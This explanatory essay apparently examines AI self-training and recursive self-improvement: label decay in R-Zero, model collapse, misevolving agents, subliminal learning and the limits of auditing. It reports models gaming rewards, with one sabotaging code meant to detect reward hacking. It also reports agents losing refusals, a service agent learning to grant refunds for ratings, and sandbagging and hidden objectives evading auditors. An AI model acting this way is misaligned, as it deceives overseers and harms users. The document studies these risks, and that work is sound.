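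Anthropic's engineers used to write code themselves, and now they mostly tell Claude what they want and review what it produces. This has made review the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Writing code faster does not help much when the reviewers are already busy, so the company is under pressure to review less carefully or to automate the reviewing too.

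In Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, people already mostly approve the monitoring systems and leave decisions about individual actions to them. One system checks actions before they happen. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Outside this monitoring, engineers presumably notice some other problems in their own work.

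People also decide whether the company has crossed its own safety thresholds, and they can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. They also thought Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up.

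### The dispute over "self"

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. Every such loop needs a signal to stand in for human judgement, such as a test that a program must pass, and the improvement can be only as good as that substitute. The substitute does not install itself. If people talk about a model that improves itself, they can easily lose sight of the company that chose the signal and decided where to use it. Salvaggio also notes that METR's assessment, with its heavy redactions, came out less than two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. (Salvaggio calls the assessment commissioned, although METR took no payment for it.)

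Salvaggio's technical objection is that the measured progress comes from tasks with automatically checkable answers, which developers also train the models on. Choosing a research question is a different kind of task. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished conference papers and the human researchers graded their attempts. The agents could set up an experiment but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. METR's staff partly share this concern and say the speed-up might be confined to well-specified tasks.

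People closer to the laboratories think the human share is shrinking fast. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that significant autonomous contributions could come soon. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models. The researcher Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. He has only a few months of data to extrapolate from.

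Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a more careful argument. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A model's overall capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficiently the training uses that computing. Researchers mainly improve the efficiency, so if better research alone is to double the overall pace, efficiency has to improve at least twice as fast as before, and perhaps three times. But research needs computing for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

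research output = √(labour × experimental computing).

With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra makes a very uncertain estimate of ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

The range depends heavily on the square root, which assumes that labour counts for half of research output. If labour counted for two-thirds, the range would be about three to five times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Even a fivefold increase would be large. People do not think five times faster than they did last year, so AI systems must be supplying a good part of the judgement in that extra work, including many small decisions that an engineer would once have made.

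These positions are largely compatible. Salvaggio is right that people installed the signals, and Cotra may well be right that more and more work now happens between human decisions. Anthropic's forecast falls somewhere in between. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company thinks AI will most likely keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of model research. But Anthropic also warns in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

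### Whom to ask, and about what

For each decision that people still make, an investigator can ask someone for the reasons. Sometimes the reasons are already on record. Zhao and colleagues explain why they excluded programs with random output, and Cowsik and colleagues explain why they rejected a reward for unpredictable sequences. A lender that trained a model on simulated borrowers might have to explain why its simulator gives a freelancer a fixed chance of default.

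People can have a good reason for a scoring rule without choosing every habit a model learns under it. Absolute Zero rewarded its solver for correct answers, with no reward for planning. Yet when the solver had to write a missing program, it often wrote a step-by-step plan in comments between the lines of code. Its answers also grew longer during training, most of all on puzzles where it had to find a missing input by trial and error. With Llama as the starting model, the same procedure occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning. They can explain why they rewarded correct answers, but they did not choose any of these habits. Whether choosing the reward is enough to make someone blameworthy for the results is a separate question.

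Someone who only approves work can answer for less. An engineer who reviewed a piece of Claude's code can say what they checked and why they accepted it, but may not know why Claude wrote it that way. When an agent's action causes harm, it usually makes more sense to question whoever designed the monitoring. That person may never have seen the action, but should be able to explain why it seemed enough for people to read 50 transcripts a week.

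## What goes wrong when a system learns from its own output?

A self-training system can learn something false or harmful even if its developers had good reasons for every decision and nobody wrote a bad rule or picked a bad example. It may treat its own wrong answers as right ones, lose rare cases from one generation to the next, find ways to score well without doing the task, or stop refusing dangerous requests. A careful developer could foresee most of these kinds of error, but not the particular mistakes.

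### Votes for the wrong answer

R-Zero's solver treats its own most common answer as correct. Suppose a question asks what happens to a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20%. The price ends up 4% lower (100 becomes 80, then 96), but it's easy to think it returns to where it began. If the solver makes that mistake in 60% of its attempts and gets the right answer in the other 40%, it will treat the wrong answer as correct.

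With ten attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote outright 63% of the time and the right answer 17%. The rest are ties. When the wrong answer wins, training makes the solver more likely to repeat it. If that raises the solver's error rate on such questions to 70%, the wrong answer will win 85% of the next votes. Adding more attempts to each vote doesn't help, because with a hundred attempts at the original error rate, the wrong answer would win about 97% of the time.

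R-Zero keeps a question for training only if three to seven of the ten attempts agree with the most common answer. This question, with a vote of six to four, would stay in.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the votes were right, using 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the reference. The pseudo-labels were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Another check, with Google's Gemini as the reference, gave 71.0% in the first round and 42.2% by the fourth. The accuracy figures from the two checks differ considerably, so neither is exact, but accuracy fell in both.

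Part of the decline occurs because the challenger learns to write harder questions, as intended. The solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions but only 47% on the third round's. The solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks still rose for three rounds, then dropped in the fourth.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the loop for ten rounds and found that many of the questions had no right answer because they were ambiguous, left out a condition or contradicted themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer OpenAI model, rated 76.5% of the first-round questions as valid, but only 39.5% of those in the fifth round. R-Zero's filter made this worse, since only about 28% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality because the solver's answers to a badly posed question should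 vary. But the filter also discards questions that the solver answers consistently, and presumably most of those are valid.

By the tenth round, the majority answer was right for only about 2% of the valid questions (counting unresolved cases as wrong). The solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks had peaked at 49.1 in the third round and had since fallen to 34.6, below the 46.2 it scored before any self-training.

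To test whether the invalid questions were causing harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the second. The model averaged 46.5 after training on the first set and 49.9 after training on the second, so bad questions account for some of the damage, though perhaps not all of it. Huang and colleagues found no single level of label accuracy at which models start to decline. Their smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving at 49%.

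Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tried putting a few human examples back. Their method, R-Few, draws on 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, or roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The challenger sees up to five of them each time it writes a question. The solver practises on both human and self-made questions, chosen for medium difficulty. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

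| Training | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Conventional training on all 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, the larger model slightly outperformed the one that had learned from all of them, while the smaller model fell 3.6 points short. Some of R-Few's advantage comes from how it selects questions. When Yu and colleagues switched that selection off, the larger model lost 1.9 points in mathematics. They measured benchmark scores, not the accuracy of the labels, so it isn't clear whether the human examples made the votes more reliable or mainly kept the questions sensible and varied.

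Li and colleagues try a different remedy, R-Quest. Before the loop starts, the solver learns to recognise invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled, and during the loop it can vote to reject a question. The model improved over ten rounds and reached its highest score, 51.9, in the last, but its majority answers in that round were right on only 55% of the valid questions. A system can evidently keep improving on benchmarks while nearly half of its labels are wrong, so a rising score is poor evidence that the labels are sound.

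The labels a model generates for its own training can become more accurate as training continues. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes *EasyRL*, a method in which a model starts with some labelled data and gradually adds its own pseudo-labels. The accuracy of these pseudo-labels rose over three rounds.

A developer who uses majority votes today can foresee that shared mistakes will become entrenched. Researchers in credit scoring described in 2019 how errors carry over between rounds, and Huang and colleagues reported R-Zero's falling accuracy when they published the method. But the votes don't show which answers are wrong, so the developer needs another way to find them.

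### Rare cases that disappear

Even if every label were right, a system could still go wrong by producing too narrow a range of examples. Suppose one in every hundred borrowers is a freelancer, and a lender's model generates 100 imaginary borrowers to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a freelancer (0.99 to the power of 100). If that happens, the next model's training data contains no freelancers, and neither does that of any later model trained only on its output. If each batch matches the proportions of the one before except for random variation, there is a 99% chance that freelancers eventually disappear from the data and a 1% chance that every borrower in it is eventually a freelancer.

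Model collapse is the progressive loss of variety and quality when models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the term widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Unusual content disappeared first. The output of later generations drifted away from the original text altogether, and by the ninth generation a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits in various colours.

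Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally throw away their old data. For a simple statistical model, they calculated how the error grows over *n* generations. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error is *n* times what it was after the first. If new data joins the old, the error is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

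which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the error would be ten times as large in one case and about 1.55 times as large in the other. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast. The original experiments also pointed in this direction, since the damage was much milder when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the real text.

Neither result applies directly to a system like R-Zero, which learns from only a selection of its output. But its questions also become less varied. When Li and colleagues sorted them by the underlying mathematical task, the five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it detects it by comparing wording. In one sample, it split the most common type of question into 22 supposedly different groups. Huang and colleagues suggest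 that a form of model collapse may explain R-Zero's eventual decline better than wrong labels do, though they did not test this.

Keeping human data in the training set also seems to help a little here. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on both human and self-made questions, its scores on ten benchmarks averaged 45.7, compared with 45.0 for human questions alone and 44.3 for self-made questions alone.

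R-Quest and the J-Zero method of Chu and colleagues both kept improving for ten rounds, but both had outside help. One used labels from a stronger model, and the other used a ready-trained judge. So the evidence no longer supports the view that training on self-made data must ruin a model. It is still unclear how much outside information a loop needs, and these tests, on models of up to eight billion weights, can't settle that for larger models or longer runs.

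Lenders that train on simulated applicants have had reason since 2024 to keep the real files and check whether small groups still appear in the simulated ones. But a lender can check only for groups it has thought of, and it might not have thought of the freelancers.

### Cheating the score

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Yu and colleagues think they found a case in R-Zero. They measured the variety of its questions by counting different pairs of neighbouring words. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 within the first 50 training steps and then recovered. But the questions became far longer during the recovery, and longer text naturally contains more different word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to their length rather than to deeper reasoning. R-Few's questions stayed about the same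 length. R-Zero's questions may have grown longer for some other reason, but padding is an easy way to avoid a penalty for similar wording.

Padded questions are mostly a nuisance, but Anthropic reported a more serious problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained a language model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass without running.

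The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had trained or rewarded. For instance, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

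One simple remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that the model otherwise learns a general lesson about what sort of system it is, and the instruction prevents this.

People wrote these coding tasks, so this was not self-training in the full sense, but the model did learn from its own attempts, graded by an automatic check it could fool. Most self-training systems have that weakness. The researchers made cheating more likely by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks. The experiment shows what can follow once a model learns to cheat, but gives little indication of how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

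Customer ratings can be an equally unreliable reward. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which assistants trained on their own conversations, selected by how satisfied simulated users were. No one added deliberately dishonest examples to the training data, but when some of the users had biased preferences, the assistants became more willing to contradict their own beliefs, as measured by their answers to the same question without pressure. The effect was strongest when the assistants simply imitated the conversations that users liked.

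Developers could have foreseen reward hacking. It is one of the oldest problems in reinforcement learning, and anyone who writes an automatic test should expect a learner to look for gaps in it. But before 2025, a careful developer could reasonably have regarded a faked test result as an isolated defect. That is much harder to argue now that a leading laboratory has published evidence that cheating on tests can spread to sabotage.

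### Agents that lose their caution

Practising harmless work can also make a system less safe, even without false labels or cheating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, which they define as an agent changing itself in a way that leads to undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and sequence of steps.

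To test how changes in weights affect safety, researchers ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps on two models with seven billion weights each, one general and one for coding. Every ten steps they gave each model a standard set of 400 harmful requests, and another model judged whether the answers were safe. The share of safe answers fluctuated but trended downward, although the models were practising only coding puzzles. Extra safety training afterwards raised the general model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

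The general model was a base model, which had learned to continue text but had received little training in refusing requests. It had little caution to lose, so this result alone is weak evidence about commercial assistants. Shao and colleagues did find a decline in a larger model that had been trained to refuse requests, but they compared it only before and after self-training.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) measures how self-training affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. Liu and colleagues applied two self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, to three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The models refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests at first and 70 to 75% after 500 steps, with most of the drop in the first 200. All three models were small, with at most four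 billion weights. To limit the drop, the researchers identified the internal features that drive refusals, which make up less than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. They report that this preserves most of the refusals with little loss of ability.

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then added those strategies to its instructions and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of such requests before the exercise and 54.4% afterwards. The share for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 40 or so cases after the exercise, it neither refused nor did what the request asked.

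The agent had stored only advice on fixing bugs. Could the extra text have distracted it from its safety training, whatever the text said? Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested that possibility. They let web-browsing agents build up memories of harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. For comparison, they replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each agent carried out:

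| Model | Before | With memories of harmless tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |

The agents therefore became less safe because of what the memories contained, not how long they were. A memory of a completed task describes how to do something but never when to decline. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents even less safe. When Zhao and colleagues instead drew the memories from a fixed set of past tasks, all seven models they tested became less safe on all three benchmarks.

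A loss of caution does not explain all of this increase. In a minority of the cases Zhao and colleagues inspected, the memory helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously tried but got wrong. On tests with household robots, this explained 39% of the new safety failures for Claude. As a remedy, they tried adding memories of refusals, which made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

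Other work supports this. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, removing the accumulated memory substantially reduced unsafe answers. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies the same problem in skills, which are written procedures that an agent saves and reuses. It tests four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the 2026 model MiniMax-M2.7. Most of the other experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may lose less of their caution, or lose it in ways these tests would miss.

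The steps an agent follows can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise a coding agent's workflow, and the resulting procedure looked harmless. The agent wrote three solutions independently and picked the best. Its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. When one attempt produced a harmless imitation of malware and another produced real malware, the selection step tended to pick the real malware because it was the more complete answer.

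Simple instructions can partly reverse the fall in refusals. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A more thorough approach is to test each new memory before keeping it. With the best settings in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), 2.5% to 4.5% of the memories that passed such tests still led to unsafe or incorrect behaviour later.

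The clearest example of misevolution involves a customer service agent. Shao and colleagues ran the agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, and it stored what it had done and how customers rated it. Every ten rounds they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It learned from this to give refunds to earn good ratings, even to customers who had not asked for one.

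This was a single simulated run with few test requests. In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance and tried them on seven leading models. On average, the models followed the misleading pattern in 71.8% of cases. They never did so without the memory. In one medical case, past patients had responded well to reassurance, so the agent recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. These tests show how readily agents follow a bad pattern once it is in their memory, but not how often real customers would put one there.

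Shao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that safety training is shallow and easily worn away, so developers had some warning before these experiments. Even without research, any shop manager who has paid staff according to customer ratings could have predicted that an agent would learn to buy good ratings with refunds. But no manager could have predicted that this would start with one particular refund between the fiftieth and sixtieth conversations.

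## Why is a self-trained system harder to audit than a written program?

Shao and colleagues could trace their agent's refund habit to its source because the agent kept its memories in ordinary language. When a system learns a similar lesson through its weights, there is no note to read. An auditor has to work out what it learned from the code, the training data, the system's behaviour, its internal calculations and any reasoning it writes out. This is roughly what each kind of evidence offers:

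| Evidence | Written program | Model trained on human records | Self-trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Contains the rule | Contains the learning procedure | Contains the learning procedure and the method for making and scoring tasks |
| Training data | None | Records of real people and events, which an auditor can check elsewhere | Tasks and answers from earlier versions of the system |
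| Tests of behaviour | The code shows where to test | The records suggest where to test | Little indication of where to test |
| Internal calculations | Readable step by step | Partly readable with special tools | Partly readable, but some concepts may have no human name |
| Written reasoning | Programmers' comments and design documents | Some language models write out their steps | The same, in a style that the system's own training has altered |

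### Code without the rule

A self-training system's code has no line like the lender's rule against debt payments above 40% of income, but an auditor can still learn from reading it. An auditor who reads R-Zero's code, for instance, can predict that shared mistakes will become entrenched, but not which ones. The code also doesn't show how well a system will learn, because that depends on the starting model too.

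### Data without an outside author

If a lender trained its model on old loan files, an auditor who doubts a file can check the bank statement or call the borrower. A puzzle from Absolute Zero has no such source, because an earlier version of the same model generated it. Unless somebody saved that version, later training has overwritten it.

A self-trained system also generates far more training data than people can read. Someone who checked one example a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than eight years to check a million. Another model can check the examples instead, as GPT-5.6-Sol did when Li and colleagues counted R-Zero's invalid questions, but the auditor then depends on that model's judgement.

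Even an auditor who could read and understand all of a system's training data might miss some of what the system learns from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. In one test, they instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked in various ways to name its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

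Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher on insecure program code, which can make a model give harmful answers in unrelated conversations. They then removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about one in ten ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

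The likely explanation is that a model uses the same weights for many purposes. Instructing a model to love owls changes its internal calculations, which slightly changes the digits it tends to pick. A student model learns to pick the same digits by adjusting its weights, and if it started from the same model as the teacher, the adjustment also moves it towards loving owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for why the teacher and student need the same starting weights, and why shuffling the numbers in each reply destroys the effect. Because the effect doesn't depend on what the data means, a filter that checks the data's meaning can't detect it.

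Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computing power by leaving a model's original weights alone and learning a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers if the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% if the test had no instruction. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but they could not examine OpenAI's training service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably.

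Other experiments extend this result. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text and found that two of five traits were transmitted strongly, two weakly and one not at all. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later generations.

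All of these students copied a teacher's text, but many self-training systems learn from scores on their own attempts. Kim and Choi (2026) tested this kind of learning in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their student wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge scored each list. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had made to prefer one animal, and the student never saw any text from it. For comparison, they repeated each run with a judge that preferred a different animal.

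Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the student's preference clearly moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, in a range that would change the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several cases the shift had no visible effect on which animal the student chose when asked. When the judges liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies also appeared in the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family, and their students were very small, with fewer than two billion weights.

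This transfer is most likely between models that share an origin, as successive versions of a self-trained system usually do. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has become careless about safety while practising on its own coding puzzles. The developer discards the model, keeps the puzzles because they look harmless, and trains the original model on them. The original model could then pick up some of the carelessness from the puzzles. This risk is extrapolated from small experiments, mostly about animals, but it is reason enough not to assume a self-made training set is safe just because nobody can see anything wrong with it.

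### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. In principle, an investigator could delete one example, train the model again and see how the output changed. Doing that for every example would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result from how each example changed the model's weights.

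A simplified version of the lender's model might have only two weights. It becomes more likely to refuse the translator if the first weight rises by 1 and the second by 2. Training on one old loan file changed the weights by 2 and 1. This file scores (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4, so it contributed to the refusal. A file that changed them by 2 and −1 scores 0 and made no difference. A file that changed them by −1 and −1 scores −3, so it made the refusal less likely.

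The standard formula, called an influence function, adds a correction:

influence = *g*(output) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(example).

Here *g*(output) is the direction the weights would have to move to make the output more likely, and *g*(example) is the direction the training example pushes them. *H* is a table of how sharply the training error curves when any two weights change together. For a model with seven billion weights, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so all practical methods approximate it.

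These approximations now work on fairly large models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models of up to 52 billion weights (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched all 160 billion tokens of a training set for the examples that most influenced a model with eight billion weights (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). That year, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many.

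Chang and colleagues also found that influential examples are often not the ones an investigator would expect. When a model stated a fact, a keyword search was better than their method at finding passages that contained the fact, but their method was better at finding passages that had affected the answer. Some of those passages only reinforced a general pattern, such as what kind of name usually follows a certain phrase. Subliminal learning would be an extreme case. A good attribution method should trace the student's preference for owls to the lists of numbers, but reading those lists would not help an auditor understand the preference.

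With a self-trained system, it's unclear what deleting an example would mean. If a lender removes one loan file, the others stay the same. But if Zhao and colleagues had removed a puzzle from an early round of Absolute Zero, the proposer would have been given different examples and written different puzzles, changing all the later data. A method that treats the later data as fixed misses this indirect effect, which may be larger than the direct one.

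An investigator who does identify an influential puzzle must then trace it to earlier puzzles to learn why the model wrote it. Errors accumulate with each step. If each step had an independent 80% chance of finding the true source, the investigator would trace five steps correctly only about a third of the time. In reinforcement learning, an attempt's effect also depends on how its score compares with those of other attempts, so the investigator needs a record of those attempts as well as the puzzle.

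### Testing what the system does

An auditor can test a system's behaviour without understanding how it works. If the system passes all of *n* randomly chosen tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/*n* of such cases. After 3,000 passes, that limit is about one case in a thousand.

Testing a system can guarantee its behavior only in cases like the ones tested. If a lender's written program uses a 40% cutoff, an auditor can read the rule and try applicants at 39%, 40% and 41%. If the lender uses a model trained on loan files, the auditor can at least see which groups are scarce in those files. A self-trained system may have a weakness in cases that its designers never considered and that never came up in its own practice.

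The best-known example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained another program solely to beat it. Their program plays so badly that human amateurs can defeat it, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

The attacking program gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and loses all the stones in the ring at once. More search doesn't fully prevent this, and the attack could still succeed when KataGo examined possible continuations ten million times for every move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman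 programs without a computer's help.

KataGo had practised by playing millions of games against itself. Probably neither side exploited the weakness, because both had it. The score kept rising, and the developers could not have detected the weakness from it.

The problem was hard to fix even once it was known. KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to the training data. But in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers gave an earlier attacking program more training, and it learned to use a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Attackers had won more often against undefended versions, so the added positions did help. The researchers also tried several rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network, but newly trained attackers beat both.

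Models trained on human data also have hidden weaknesses, so self-play is not the only cause. The Go experiments mainly show that an excellent average score is little evidence of how a system performs in the worst case, even in a game where anyone can tell who won. A lending system is harder to check because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An auditor could test the system on simulated applicants, but the results would depend on the simulator's assumptions.

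### Looking inside

People can discover some of what a self-trained system has learned by examining its internal calculations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned without human games. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that is stronger in some chess positions than in others. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that did not appear in records of human play.

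Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions. All four improved. The group was too small to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge.

An auditor needs more than the study by Schut and colleagues provides. They selected concepts that were easy to teach, so we can't tell from their study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is easy to teach. The grandmasters also learned from examples, with no definition in words, and a lender could hardly send the translator a set of example borrowers instead of a reason. Investigators can look inside a model trained on loan files for things that people already have names for, such as missed payments, but in a self-trained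 system the important distinction may be one that nobody has thought to look for.

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which has become an important source of evidence about why they act as they do. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that this evidence is shrinking, as models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

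### A test of the auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had planted in a language model. They trained the model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. It had apparently learned a general aim of giving reward models whatever answers they score highly.

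Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data and using tools that pick out concepts in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

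One exercise with four teams can't show how much each kind of access helped, especially since the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. The exercise was also easier in one respect than a real audit of a self-trained system, because people had written the objective into documents that the teams could search for. Nobody writes such a document when an agent learns on its own that refunds earn good ratings.

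Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a successful audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors with this access examined five models, some of which other researchers had trained to do worse on tests than they could. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming.

A lender that rents a model from an AI company is usually in the position of the fourth team in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. It can send the model as many test applications as it likes, but it cannot inspect the weights or the training data. Yet the lender is the first organisation the translator will ask for an explanation.

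### Who may look, and at what

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company before release. It points to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test. Apollo Research also argues that the danger depends on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and outsiders can't observe those procedures by questioning the model.

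Self-training gives developers a further reason to let evaluators in early. If a developer keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, an auditor can put new questions to the version that generated each self-made training example, or have it repeat the task.

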